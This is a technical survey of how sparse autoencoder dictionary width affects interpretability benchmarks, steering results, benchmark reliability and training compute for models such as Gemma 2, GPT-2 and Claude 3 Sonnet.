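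Targeted probe perturbation uses a separate classifier for each of several classes, such as five professions. Researchers zero the latents most relevant to one class and measure how much more accuracy that class's classifier loses than the others do on average. If it loses 30 percentage points and the others lose an average of 5, the score is 0.25.

In Gemma Scope, both scores got worse as dictionaries widened from 16,000 to a million latents, on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Wider dictionaries reconstruct better, so choosing a width by reconstruction would favor a dictionary that does worse on these two tests.

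RAVEL changes the subject model's output. For example, to make the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language spoken there, the method copies the values of some latents from the token "Tokyo" to the token "Paris". A training procedure selects these latents using thousands of examples of facts that should change and facts that shouldn't.

Width has a small positive effect here. Vafaii and colleagues found that widening standard SAEs 32-fold raised their scores by less than 0.02, to just under 0.75. Splitting may do less harm in this test because training can find the pieces of a concept by itself. In SAEBench, a method that also learns its own directions scores 0.87, so widening closes only a small part of the gap between standard SAEs and that method.

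For unlearning, the researchers select 10 or 20 latents that fire often on texts about dangerous biology and rarely on Wikipedia text. Whenever one of these latents fires, they clamp it to a large negative value. They look for the setting that most reduces correct answers to questions about dangerous biology while keeping accuracy on unrelated subjects above 99%.

The layer matters more than the width in this test. Unlearning scores were close to zero at every width on the last of the three layers tested in each Gemma model. The evidence is narrow because Gemma 2 2B scored high enough to be worth testing on only one of the available question sets.

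### How far do the effects of one latent spread?

A latent is easier to steer with if changing it affects only a few things. OpenAI researchers measured this on GPT-2 small by setting latents to zero one at a time and recording how the logits (the scores from which the model calculates next-token probabilities) changed over 16 positions. At each position they subtracted the median change, since raising every logit equally leaves the probabilities unchanged.

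If v is the list of all these changes and N is its length, the measure is

spread = (sum of |v_i|)² / (N × sum of v_i²)

If m of the N logits change by the same amount and the rest don't change, the spread is m/N, the share of logits affected. When the changes are unequal, the spread is an effective share.

Wider dictionaries generally had a lower spread. Increasing the number of active latents, k, also lowered it, until the trend reversed at k = 512. All the SAEs had a spread of 10 to 14%, compared with 60% for zeroing a single dimension of the residual stream, so using latents instead of raw dimensions made much more difference than choosing a better width. Even 10% of GPT-2's vocabulary is about 5,000 tokens, so the effects still reach far more than a few words. Zeroing a latent is also a gentler change than steering, which often pushes the latent well above its usual values.

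*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured the effects of adding a latent's direction. One experiment compared dictionaries of 32,000 and 128,000 latents from Llama Scope, an open collection of SAEs for Llama-3.1 8B. The model, layers, texts and steering strength were the same for both.

Duan aimed to predict two measures of steering's side effects, stability and collateral, from statistics available before steering, such as how close a latent's direction is to its neighbours. Stability is the absolute cosine similarity between the change in logits on each text and the average change across texts. Collateral is the number of latents at a later layer that change by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the change in logits.

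Prediction worked at both widths. Using the fuller set of statistics instead of firing frequency alone raised the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects by 0.45 in the narrow dictionary and 0.42 in the wide one. Duan then used the predictions to pick 25 latents that should steer cleanly and 25 that should not, and tested both groups on new texts.

| Latents in the dictionary | Predicted to be | Stability (higher is better) | Collateral (lower is better) |
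|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | Clean | 0.220 | 0.209 |
| 32,000 | Messy | 0.212 | 0.281 |
| 128,000 | Clean | 0.260 | 0.248 |
| 128,000 | Messy | 0.222 | 0.293 |

The difference in side effects between the clean and messy groups was statistically significant in the narrow dictionary but not in the wide one. With only 25 latents per group, this is weak evidence that side effects are harder to avoid in the wide dictionary.

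The table also can't show which dictionary steers with fewer side effects. Duan widened the SAE at the later layer too, so the collateral counts for the two widths come from different sets of latents. Stability can be compared across widths, and it was slightly higher in the wide dictionary, but only in small groups picked for another purpose.

### Fewer latents, more successful steering?

Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, unintentionally changed the number of usable latents. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents and k = 40 on Pythia-70M, a small open model, and added a penalty on the squared size of the SAE's weights. About 90% of the latents collapsed, leaving 1,699 alive. They count a latent as alive if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity above 0.1, rather than by whether it fires.

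They drew 300 live latents from each SAE, had a language model explain them, and steered with each explained latent on three prompts. GPT-5.1 judged whether the steered text had moved towards the explained concept. Steering succeeded in 57 of 900 attempts (6.3%) without the penalty and 72 of 555 (13.0%) with it.

The penalised SAE had fewer steering attempts because 115 of its 300 latents had no valid explanation. Counting those as failures would lower its success rate to 8.0%, close enough to 6.3% that the difference could be chance. That assumption is pessimistic, since nobody steered with those latents, but the doubling depends heavily on leaving them out.

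The ordinary SAE's larger dictionary may still offer more usable latents than the penalised SAE's, even though a randomly chosen latent is less likely to work. On the same pessimistic count, steering once with every live latent would succeed about 1,040 times in the ordinary SAE and about 140 times in the penalised one. Some of those successes would probably repeat the same concept, so the number of distinct concepts is probably lower.

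Jedryszek and Crook suspect that the penalty helps mainly by selecting a smaller dictionary, but they did not train an ordinary SAE with about 1,700 latents to check. The penalty may also have changed which latents survived, so without that comparison the result is a reason to test smaller dictionaries but isn't evidence that they steer better.

Width had almost no effect in a test on images. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) describes steering CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify images more accurately. With 64 active latents, accuracy was 64.54%, 64.52% and 64.54% for dictionaries 4, 8 and 16 times as wide as the activation vector. The test covered only a narrow range of widths, and image classification is much simpler to steer than a page of text.

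Small differences in steering results between single SAEs would mean little. *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model* (2026) reports that changing only the random seed moved a steering result on an astronomy model by up to 18.4 percentage points.

### SAEs against other steering methods

Most of the debate about SAE steering is about whether it works as well as simpler methods, and the studies that test this don't vary width. The main one is AxBench, for which Wu and colleagues took 500 concepts for each of four layers in the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using automatically written explanations of Gemma Scope latents.

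AxBench compared SAE steering with prompting, LoRA, difference-in-means and ReFT-r1. LoRA fine-tunes a model through small added matrices. Difference-in-means steers with the average activation on examples of the concept minus the average on other examples. ReFT-r1, which the paper introduced, learns one direction for both detecting a concept and steering towards it. The scores below are harmonic means, with a maximum of 2.

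| Model and layer | Prompting | LoRA | ReFT-r1 | Difference-in-means | SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, layer 10 | 0.698 | 0.637 | 0.633 | 0.297 | 0.177 |
| 2B, layer 20 | 0.731 | 0.641 | 0.509 | 0.178 | 0.151 |
| 9B, layer 20 | 1.075 | 0.602 | 0.630 | 0.322 | 0.191 |
| 9B, layer 31 | 1.072 | 0.580 | 0.401 | 0.158 | 0.140 |
| Average | 0.894 | 0.615 | 0.543 | 0.239 | 0.165 |

LoRA, ReFT-r1 and difference-in-means used labelled examples of each concept, while the SAE latents were chosen using only their explanations. To make the comparison fairer, Wu and colleagues also used the examples to pick the latent that best detected each concept. This raised the average AUC for detection from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly, from 0.165 to 0.157.

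Wu and colleagues also released a larger dataset covering 16,000 Gemma Scope concepts, which suggests that at least part of the benchmark used dictionaries of about 16,000 latents. These scores don't show whether a wider dictionary would have narrowed the gap.

### Choosing latents by what they do

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argue that many of the latents AxBench used were the wrong ones for steering. A latent can respond to a concept in the text without making the model write about it. For example, when they strongly amplified an early-layer latent that fires on the word "primary", the model repeated "school", as if continuing a sentence after "primary". When they steered with a later-layer latent that promotes the word "hair", the model wrote a fluent sentence about a girl's hair.

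To find latents of the second sort, they calculate an output score:

1. Project the latent's direction onto the vocabulary and list the 20 tokens it promotes most.
2. Steer strongly with the latent after the neutral words "In my experience,".
3. Take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens in the model's prediction and calculate (1 − r/V) × p, where r is its rank, p its probability and V the size of the vocabulary.
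4. Subtract the same quantity without steering.

A high output score means that steering with a latent makes the latent's own tokens likely. In Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 latents, high scores occurred mostly in the last third of the model's layers. Latents with high output scores rarely fired on the tokens they promoted, so reading the texts that activate a latent is a poor way to find high-scoring latents.

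Arad and colleagues then repeated the AxBench test on Gemma 2 9B with AxBench's own pairs of concepts and latents. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the average steering score from 0.293 to 0.546 at layer 20 and from 0.387 to 0.470 at layer 31. With this filter, SAEs scored close to LoRA at layer 20, but only about half as high as prompting.

Selection explains only part of the improvement over AxBench. Before filtering, scores in the repeated test were already well above the 0.191 and 0.140 that Wu and colleagues reported. At layer 31, this gap accounts for three-quarters of the total increase. Arad and colleagues suggest that different test instructions or an unstable language-model judge could explain the gap.

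The filter also drops concepts whose latents steer badly, while the scores for LoRA and prompting still cover every concept. A researcher who needs to steer towards a particular concept may find that the filter has dropped it. A wider dictionary might then help by offering several related latents, one of which could strongly affect the output. Nobody has tested this, although calculating output scores at several widths would be straightforward.

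Jørgensen and Hansen used wider SAEs, with about 131,000 latents, on layers 17 and 32 of the same 9B model. They matched latents to tags that people had given posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, instead of relying on explanations written by a language model. They removed latents with an output score below 0.001, kept up to 50 of the best matches from each site, and tuned the steering strength separately for each latent.

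On several sites, the average steering score came close to AxBench's score for LoRA but stayed below prompting. However, tags such as "baseball" are simpler than many of AxBench's concepts, and prompting also scored higher on the tags. Jørgensen and Hansen took the LoRA score from AxBench instead of running LoRA on the tags, so LoRA might have scored higher on them too.

Removing the output score from their method reduced performance only modestly, so careful labelling may provide much of the benefit that Arad and colleagues got from testing effects directly. SAEs with about 10 active latents per token also steered roughly as well as denser ones of the same width.

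Jørgensen and Hansen used a larger dictionary than AxBench and got better scores, but they also changed the concepts, the layers, how they chose latents and how they set the steering strength. Any of these changes could explain the better scores, so the comparison doesn't show that the larger dictionary helped.

### Google's recommended width

Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* recommends SAEs with 262,000 latents, 30 to 60 of them active per token, for finding latents to steer with. It adds that SAEs with 16,000 or 65,000 latents may also be useful, but gives no steering results by width to support this advice.

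The recommendation is plausible for these SAEs because Google trained them with a version of the Matryoshka loss. In SAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs generally got better at removing spurious correlations as they widened, while most other kinds got worse. The recommendation may not apply to ordinary SAEs, including the original Gemma Scope collection. Someone choosing a width for a particular concept can compare dictionaries by taking the latent with the highest output score in each, tuning its steering strength and grading the resulting text.

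## Can current benchmarks tell whether a wider dictionary is better?

Current benchmarks can't settle whether a wider dictionary is better. Two of the tests on which wide dictionaries do worse, spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation, failed an audit in 2026. The more reliable tests passed, but only on SAEs of equal width. Many published comparisons also vary sparsity, training data or random seed along with width.

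Nobody has a list of the concepts a language model represents, so researchers can't check an SAE's latents against it. Instead, they test the SAE on something a good SAE should do well. If the score stays flat as the dictionary widens, the extra latents may be useless, or the test may be unable to detect what they add.

### Which tests give repeatable scores?

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, David Chanin examined six evaluations from SAEBench: the two above, automated interpretability, RAVEL and two versions of sparse probing. The older version of sparse probing uses five datasets. The newer one, sae-probes, uses the 113 tasks that Kantamneni and colleagues assembled. Chanin lists five properties that a good proxy should have:

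- It rises with the SAE's true quality, where someone knows that quality.
- It rises as the SAE trains.
- It gives nearly the same score when someone reruns it on the same SAE with another random seed.
- It separates SAEs by more than their scores fluctuate from one training checkpoint to the next.
- It ranks SAEs the same way when someone changes an arbitrary setting, such as how many latents to zero.

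To measure repeatability, Chanin ran each evaluation five times on a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents. If the scores have standard deviation s, two single runs must differ by about 3.93 × s for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level. Chanin also ran them five times on an SAE with 16,000 latents on the same layer, which allows a small comparison of widths. The scores below are averages over the five runs, and the last column applies to single runs on the wider SAE.

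| Evaluation | 16,000 latents | 65,000 latents | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Older sparse probing, one latent | 0.756 | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.820 | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.696 | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| Spurious correlation removal, 10 latents | 0.287 | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 10 latents | 0.037 | 0.025 | 0.039 |

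The wider SAE looks slightly better on two tests and much worse on spurious correlation removal. Sparse probing shows no change on one version of the test and a drop of 3.4 points on the other. Width may not explain any of these differences, because Google trained the wider SAE on twice as many tokens and the two may differ in sparsity. The thresholds also cover only the noise from rerunning a test, not the variation from training a second SAE of the same width.

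A benchmark can give repeatable scores and still not measure whether an SAE is better. Chanin followed four SAEs with 32,768 latents through 1.5 billion tokens of training. Reconstruction, both kinds of probing, automated interpretability and RAVEL disentanglement improved. But spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation got worse for all four SAEs when the tests zeroed 50 or more latents. With the usual 10, spurious correlation removal still got worse for two of them. Taken at face value, these two scores would mean that training makes an SAE worse. Since Google's wider dictionaries were trained for longer, some of the decline in these scores with width could be due to the extra training.

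### Synthetic data with known directions

Artificial activations allow a stricter check, because their makers know the right answer. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, generate activation vectors of 768 numbers from 16,384 known directions in four steps:

1. Choose which directions are present. The commonest has a base frequency of 40% and the rarest 0.05%, and some tend to occur together.
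2. Enforce a hierarchy. About two-thirds of the directions form 128 trees, in which a child can be present only if its parent is, and only one child of each parent can be present at a time. "Golden retriever", for example, implies "dog".
3. Draw a strength c_i for each direction d_i that is present.
4. Add everything up: x = sum of c_i × d_i, plus a constant offset.

Each vector contains about 34 directions on average. The SAE trains on x alone. Afterwards, the researchers pair its decoder directions one to one with the true ones and average the cosine similarities of the pairs. They also compute an F1 score for how well each latent detects the presence of its closest true direction.

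Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five kinds of SAE, each with 4,096 latents. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries, recovered the true directions best and reached the highest F1, about 0.88, but reconstructed poorly. Matching Pursuit SAEs pick latents one at a time and subtract each one's contribution before picking the next, which gave the best reconstruction but poor recovery. When the researchers packed the same directions into fewer dimensions, Matching Pursuit SAEs reconstructed even better but recovered the directions less well, probably because overlapping directions give a flexible encoder more ways to fit a vector with the wrong latents.

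This is direct evidence that an SAE's reconstruction accuracy can fail to reflect its quality. If an SAE trained on a real language model probes well but reconstructs badly, the probing test might simply be misleading. Here the researchers compare the SAE with the directions that generated the data, so a faulty proxy can't explain the mismatch.

Choi, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond SAEs*, report an even wider gap. With 3,072 true directions, a TopK SAE matched them with an average cosine of 0.98 and explained 81% of the variance. With 12,288 true directions, the average cosine was only 0.18, yet the SAE explained 40% of the variance. In a space of that size, a random direction typically has a cosine of about 0.15 with the nearest of 16,384 others, so this SAE found almost none of the true directions.

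Neither experiment settles what widening does. The first compares designs at one width, and the second makes the data harder.

### Do benchmark scores track the truth?

Chanin used the SynthSAEBench data to test three of the SAEBench evaluations on 35 SAEs with 4,096 latents each, leaving out automated interpretability and RAVEL because they need real text. The table gives the rank correlation between each evaluation's scores and how well the SAEs recover the true directions. A value of 1 means the evaluation ranks the SAEs in the right order, and −1 means it reverses the order.

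| Evaluation | Latents used | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing for single directions | 1, 4, 16 | 0.70, 0.76, 0.49 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 10, 100, 500 | −0.03, 0.46, 0.60 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 10, 100, 500 | 0.65, −0.15, −0.64 |

Spurious correlation removal looks acceptable with 10 latents, but it ranked a perfect SAE, built from the true directions and their exact values, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. On variants of the synthetic data, its correlation ranged from 0.90 to −0.10, though each variant had only five trained SAEs. Chanin recommends dropping both this test and targeted probe perturbation. The fall in both scores as width increases in Gemma Scope is therefore weak evidence against wide dictionaries.

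Sparse probing passed, but the synthetic version shows how a flat score can mislead. With 16 latents, nearly every trained SAE detected single directions with more than 99% accuracy, although their recovery scores ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Scores on real text are far from that ceiling, but probing never uses the decoder, so it can still miss faults there. When Chanin shuffled the decoder directions of a Gemma Scope SAE so that they no longer matched their latents, the older probing score went from 0.858 to 0.857 and the interpretability score stayed at 0.790, while RAVEL disentanglement fell from 0.697 to 0.290. A flat probing score therefore can't show whether widening gives better directions for steering.

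These checks also compare SAEs of the same width. A test that ranks 4,096-latent SAEs correctly might still give higher scores to wide or narrow dictionaries for reasons unrelated to quality.

Researchers can't use synthetic data to determine how wide a dictionary a real model needs. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso assume that every concept is a straight direction, which leaves out curved structures such as circles, and they had to guess the number of concepts, their overlap and their hierarchy. Choi and colleagues found that recovery depends on such choices. It dropped sharply as they added true directions or made some much more common than others, and they consider it unclear which setting best resembles real activations.

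### What else changes with width?

Sparsity is the easiest confound to miss. In Gemma Scope, it affected single-latent probing accuracy more than width did. If the activation rule doesn't fix the number of active latents, researchers can train several SAEs at each width and interpolate to a common sparsity, as *The Geometric Wall* does.

The amount of training data can also change scores at a fixed width. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on 5 million to 500 million tokens. For one ReLU SAE with 16,000 latents on Gemma 2 2B, this hundredfold increase barely changed the fraction of loss recovered (0.993 to 0.995), but it raised the older probing score from 0.756 to 0.805 and lowered the RAVEL score from 0.657 to 0.641. With a stronger sparsity penalty, the probing score rose by only 0.017, which is within the noise.

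The latents changed much more than the scores, so two dictionaries can score alike even when most of their latents differ. Ghosh and colleagues counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of a single latent in the SAE trained on 500 million tokens. In a BatchTopK SAE with 16,000 latents, 2% of latents were shared after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million.

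Dead latents and random seeds add further problems, as an experiment outside language shows. In *A survey detection channel overrides the pixels in an astronomical foundation model*, Ihor Kendiukhov studied AION-1, a model that estimates properties of galaxies such as brightness. One of its inputs is a map of where objects are in an image. Shifting that map makes the brightness estimate collapse, and Kendiukhov measured how much of the collapse steering could reverse. The table covers BatchTopK dictionaries with 32 active latents.

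| Latents | Live latents | Normalised error | Collapse reversed, three seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,048 | About 2,050 | 0.049 | 62.8%, 63.9%, 45.5% |
| 8,192 | About 7,300 | 0.031–0.032 | 31.5%, 26.0%, 34.2% |
| 32,768 | About 9,200 | 0.048–0.051 | 54.2%, 69.7%, 52.2% |

The last fourfold widening adds only about 25% more live latents. With 16 active latents, the widest dictionary has fewer live latents than the middle one, about 3,400 compared with 4,200. It also has a higher error, yet it had the best steering result of the 15 dictionaries in the study, at 74.7%.

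The 18.4-point spread between seeds occurred at 2,048 latents, although all three dictionaries had the same error. Someone who trained one dictionary with 2,048 latents and one with 32,768 could have found that widening improved steering by 24 points or worsened it by 12, depending on the seeds. The middle width did worse in every run, so width may matter here, but steering did not steadily improve or worsen as width increased.

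Random seeds also affect benchmark scores on language models. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE on Gemma 2 2B, three times each. The versions differed only in how many nested dictionaries each training step used. Differences between versions were clearly larger than the noise on only seven of 34 scores. Four of the seven were basic measures such as reconstruction error and the share of live latents. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five, and RAVEL disentanglement.

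Agreement between seeds may be a useful measure. In Choi and colleagues' synthetic experiments, the SAEs whose directions agreed most across seeds tended to be closest to the true directions, with a correlation of 0.90. Researchers can measure this agreement on a real model without knowing its concepts. However, a training method could produce the same errors with every seed, so agreement alone doesn't prove that the latents are right.

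### Choosing the best of a million latents

Wider dictionaries contain more latents that match a concept by luck, and this can distort benchmark scores too. Suppose that none of n latents has anything to do with a concept. Over N labelled examples, each latent's correlation with the label still differs from zero by chance, typically by about 1/√N. The largest of these chance correlations is roughly

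√(2 ln n / N)

| Labelled examples | Best of 16,384 latents | Best of 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| 1,000 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| 10,000 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The effect grows slowly because it depends on the logarithm of the width, but it can still matter when the gains being measured are small. If a latent fires on half the texts and the classes are balanced, a correlation of r corresponds to an accuracy of (1 + r)/2. With 1,000 examples, the best irrelevant latent appears to be 57.0% accurate in the narrow dictionary and 58.3% in the wide one. A researcher who picks and scores latents on the same examples could therefore see a gain of over a point from width alone, more than the 0.6 points that standard SAEs gained from a 32-fold widening.

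Scoring on new examples removes this advantage, since an irrelevant latent then scores about 50%. It also biases the comparison against wide dictionaries, because a latent that did well by chance in training may have displaced a useful one. With 1,000 training examples, a latent with a true correlation of 0.15 is much more likely to be displaced in the wide dictionary than in the narrow one, while a latent with a true correlation of 0.5 is safe in both.

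The formula treats latents as independent and their chance correlations as normally distributed, so it probably overstates the effect. A latent that fires on fewer than about 2% of the texts can't reach a correlation of 0.14 even if all those texts belong to one class, and most of the extra latents in a wide dictionary rarely fire. Researchers can measure the real size of the effect by shuffling the labels and repeating the whole selection at each width.

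### An experiment that would isolate width

Existing studies already contain parts of a fair test. *Aligned Training* (2026) describes SAEs with 4,000, 16,000 and 65,000 latents, all trained on the same 50 million tokens and compared at matched sparsity. In its experiment on artificial manifolds, *The Geometric Wall* uses one stopping rule for five widths. A fuller experiment on a language model could work like this:

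1. Train TopK SAEs with 16,000 to a million latents on the same layer and the same stream of activations, with k fixed.
2. Compare them after equal numbers of tokens, then train each to convergence and compare them again. The first comparison puts wide dictionaries at a disadvantage and the second gives them more data, so a result that holds in both is unlikely to come from training length.
3. Repeat every width with several seeds and report the number of live latents.
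4. Score each SAE with sae-probes and RAVEL disentanglement, using held-out examples and a control with shuffled labels.

The number of seeds needed to compare two widths depends on the test. Steering results on the astronomy model had a standard deviation of about 8.5 points between seeds. With that much noise, a 10-point difference between two widths would need about seven seeds per width to reach significance, and a 5-point difference would need about 24. Probing accuracy varies much less between seeds, so a few might be enough.

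A parallel series on SynthSAEBench, with widths from about 1,000 to 16,000 latents, would show whether the scores still track true quality when width changes. Researchers should report recovery separately for common and rare directions. A wider SAE has to match more rare directions, so its average recovery could fall even if it recovered the common ones better. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that squared error rewards a narrow SAE for mixing several directions into one latent. Widening should reduce that mixing but may increase absorption, and researchers could measure both because the benchmark's true directions are known.

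## What does a million-latent dictionary cost, and is the gain worth it?

Training an SAE with about a million latents on one layer of Gemma 2 9B takes about 256 times as much compute as training one with 16,384 latents, but only about 0.2% of the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B itself. Compute rises faster than width, however, so a billion-latent SAE would take hundreds of times as much compute as Gemma 2 9B did. Researchers who have labelled examples of a concept seldom need a wide SAE. Those searching for rare, unlabelled concepts have the best reason to train one, unless a suitable one is already free to download.

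### Operations per token

An SAE with n latents, trained on activation vectors of d numbers, has two weight matrices with nd weights each. Multiplying a vector by one of these matrices takes about 2nd floating-point operations (FLOPs), half of them multiplications and half additions. Ordinary training does six products of this size for every token:

1. The encoder calculates a reading for each latent.
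2. The decoder builds the reconstruction.
3. Training calculates the gradient for the decoder's weights.
4. It passes the error back to the latents.
5. It calculates the gradient for the encoder's weights.
6. It passes the error back to the offset that the SAE subtracts from its input.

The total is 12nd FLOPs per token. Most of this work is multiplication by zero, because only k latents are active. Gao and colleagues wrote sparse kernels, low-level routines that skip the zeros. Steps 2 to 5 then involve only the active latents, and summing over the batch first means step 6 takes almost no compute. Step 1 still needs all n latents, because finding the largest readings requires calculating all of them. The total therefore falls to about 2nd FLOPs per token at best, a sixth of the original.

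For Gemma 2 9B, d is 3,584. The table applies these formulas to the widths and token counts that Lieberum and colleagues used.

| | 16,384 latents | 1,048,576 latents |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 117 million | 7.5 billion |
| Training tokens | 4 billion | 16 billion |
| FLOPs per token, dense | 7.0 × 10^8 | 4.5 × 10^10 |
| Total FLOPs, dense | 2.8 × 10^18 | 7.2 × 10^20 |
| Total FLOPs, sparse kernels at best | 4.7 × 10^17 | 1.2 × 10^20 |
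| Memory during training | 1.9 GB | 120 GB |

The wide SAE has 64 times as many latents and trains on four times as many tokens, which gives the factor of 256. The memory figures assume 32-bit numbers and cover the weights, their gradients and the two running averages that the Adam optimiser keeps for each weight.

Lieberum and colleagues report that eight of Google's TPUv3 chips could process a batch for an SAE with 131,072 latents in 45 milliseconds. At their batch size of 4,096, processing 8 billion tokens would take about a day. If that measurement was for Gemma 2 9B, the same chips running at the same speed would train the narrow SAE in the table in about an hour and a half and the wide one in about 16 days. In practice, Google moved many of its widest SAEs to newer chips.

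Memory becomes the harder problem at larger widths. With OpenAI's usual batch of 131,072 tokens, an encoder with 16 million latents computes about 2.2 trillion latent values per batch. Gao and colleagues split that SAE into 512 parts, which had to exchange their largest values to find the top k overall. They say a naive implementation can be ten times slower at this scale.

### Producing and storing the activations

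The subject model also has to run on the training text. A forward pass takes about two FLOPs per weight for each token, so running Gemma 2 9B up to its middle takes about 9 billion FLOPs per token. For the narrow SAE, this totals 3.6 × 10^19 FLOPs, about 13 times the compute used to train the SAE. For the wide one, it totals 1.4 × 10^20, a fifth of the training compute. A researcher who starts with only text therefore needs about 22 times as much compute for the wide SAE as for the narrow one, compared with 256 times for SAE training alone.

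With sparse kernels, running Gemma up to the middle layer can take slightly more compute than training a million-latent SAE on the resulting activations. Further reducing the SAE's compute per token would then save little unless the SAE also needed fewer tokens.

Storing the activations means they can be generated once and used to train many SAEs. At 32 bits per number, one vector from Gemma 2 9B takes up 14,336 bytes, so 8 billion vectors from a single location in the model fill about 100 tebibytes (TiB). Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days usually costs at least ten times less than generating them again. Storage also let them retrain SAEs with other settings at any time. Generating activations during training makes more sense if disk space is short, or if the researchers know all their settings in advance and can train every SAE in a single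 pass.

The disks also have to be fast, because training one SAE on Gemma 2 9B without waiting for data requires reading more than a gibibyte per second. Google set up servers that read each batch once and passed it to several training runs.

### How many tokens does a wider dictionary need?

Google trained its wider SAEs on more tokens, but raised the number of tokens only fourfold while the width rose 64-fold. This limited the compute needed but left the widest SAEs short of convergence. OpenAI found that on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to converge grows as n^0.65, where n is the width. Since compute per token grows with n, total compute grows as n^1.65, so doubling the width takes about 3.1 times as much compute.

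The coverage results on Claude 3 Sonnet suggest that training compute grows even faster with width. Templeton and colleagues found that a dictionary with n live latents covers concepts down to a frequency of about one in n tokens. If training has to include each of these concepts at least a fixed number of times, m, it needs about m × n tokens. The total compute is then 12 × m × d × n², so doubling the width quadruples it.

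The published training runs fall well short of this second rule. A concept that appears once in n tokens, where n is the number of latents, would appear about 244,000 times in the training data of Google's SAE with 16,384 latents, about 15,000 times for its SAE with a million, and about 2,400 times for OpenAI's SAE with 16 million, which trained on 40 billion tokens. Nobody has established how many examples a latent needs, so fewer than the rule requires may be enough.

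The next table extends both rules to wider dictionaries on one layer of Gemma 2 9B. It assumes that 4 billion tokens are just enough for 16,384 latents and that training is dense. The percentages and multiples compare the compute used to train the SAE with the compute used to train Gemma 2 9B. The latter was roughly 4.2 × 10^23 FLOPs, judging by Google's figures for the whole Gemma Scope collection.

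| Latents | Compute grows as n^1.65 | Compute grows as n² |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 2.7 × 10^21 (0.6%) | 1.2 × 10^22 (3%) |
| 16 million | 2.6 × 10^23 (62%) | 3.0 × 10^24 (7 times) |
| 1 billion | 2.5 × 10^26 (600 times) | 1.2 × 10^28 (29,000 times) |

A large lab has enough compute to train a million-latent SAE under either rule. At 16 million latents, training one SAE on one layer takes about as much compute as training the subject model, or several times more. Sparse kernels could reduce these figures by up to a factor of six, but widening the SAE another fourfold would increase them by more than that.

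### Paying for latents that never fire

The encoder computes a value for every latent on every token, so dead latents use as much compute at that step as live ones. The last column below shows the total number of latents divided by the number still alive at the end of training.

| SAE | Dead | Live latents | Latents paid for per live latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 1.0 |
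| Anthropic, 4 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1.5 |
| Anthropic, 34 million | 65% | 11.7 million | 2.9 |
| OpenAI, 16 million | 7% | 15.6 million | 1.1 |

OpenAI's SAE is half as wide as Anthropic's largest but has more live latents. The two teams used different subject models and training methods, but they defined dead latents the same way.

A latent dies because training stops correcting it. If its reading is never among the k largest, TopK sets it to zero, it has no effect on the reconstruction, and it receives no gradient that could bring it back. Gao and colleagues mostly solved this with two changes. They started each latent's encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction, and they added a second loss, which they call AuxK:

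1. Flag the latents that have not fired for about 10 million tokens.
2. Calculate the error, x − x̂, that the live latents leave.
3. Let the flagged latents with the largest readings, typically 512 of them, try to reconstruct that error.
4. Add the squared error of this attempt to the main loss, usually multiplied by 1/32.

AuxK trains dead latents to reconstruct what the rest of the dictionary misses. It reuses the encoder's output, so it adds only about 10% to the compute, which is worthwhile when 65% of the dictionary would otherwise be dead.

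Matched starting directions are probably not enough alone to prevent dead latents. Anthropic used them too, and in April 2024 reported that fewer than 1% of latents were dead and that widths in the low millions caused no problems. A month later, more than a third of the latents in the 4-million-latent SAE for Claude 3 Sonnet were dead. Anthropic's SAEs also had an L1 penalty, so the missing AuxK loss may not be the only reason so many latents were dead.

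Some latents in the largest dictionaries may also be counted as dead only because they fire rarely. A latent that fires on average once in 12 million tokens has a 43% chance of staying silent in a sample of 10 million. The true share of wasted latents in Anthropic's largest SAE may therefore be somewhat below 65%. Dead-latent counts can also understate waste, because a latent that AuxK has revived is not necessarily useful.

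### What whole collections have cost

Lieberum and colleagues report that Gemma Scope took more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. GPT-3 has 175 billion weights and trained on about 300 billion tokens, which comes to about 3.15 × 10^23 FLOPs, so Gemma Scope took at least 6 × 10^22 FLOPs. Google DeepMind (2024) put Gemma Scope's compute at about 15% of that used to train Gemma 2 9B. The team also stored about 20 pebibytes of activations.

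Google trained more than 2,000 SAEs with this budget, counting each sparsity level separately. A single million-latent SAE on Gemma 2 9B accounts for only about 1% of the total, so most of the budget went to covering every layer and sublayer at several sparsity levels. Google trained SAEs this wide on just three layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B.

For Gemma Scope 2, McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data, roughly five times as much as for the original Gemma Scope, and trained more than a trillion weights. The collection covers all sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Google's announcement doesn't include a compute figure.

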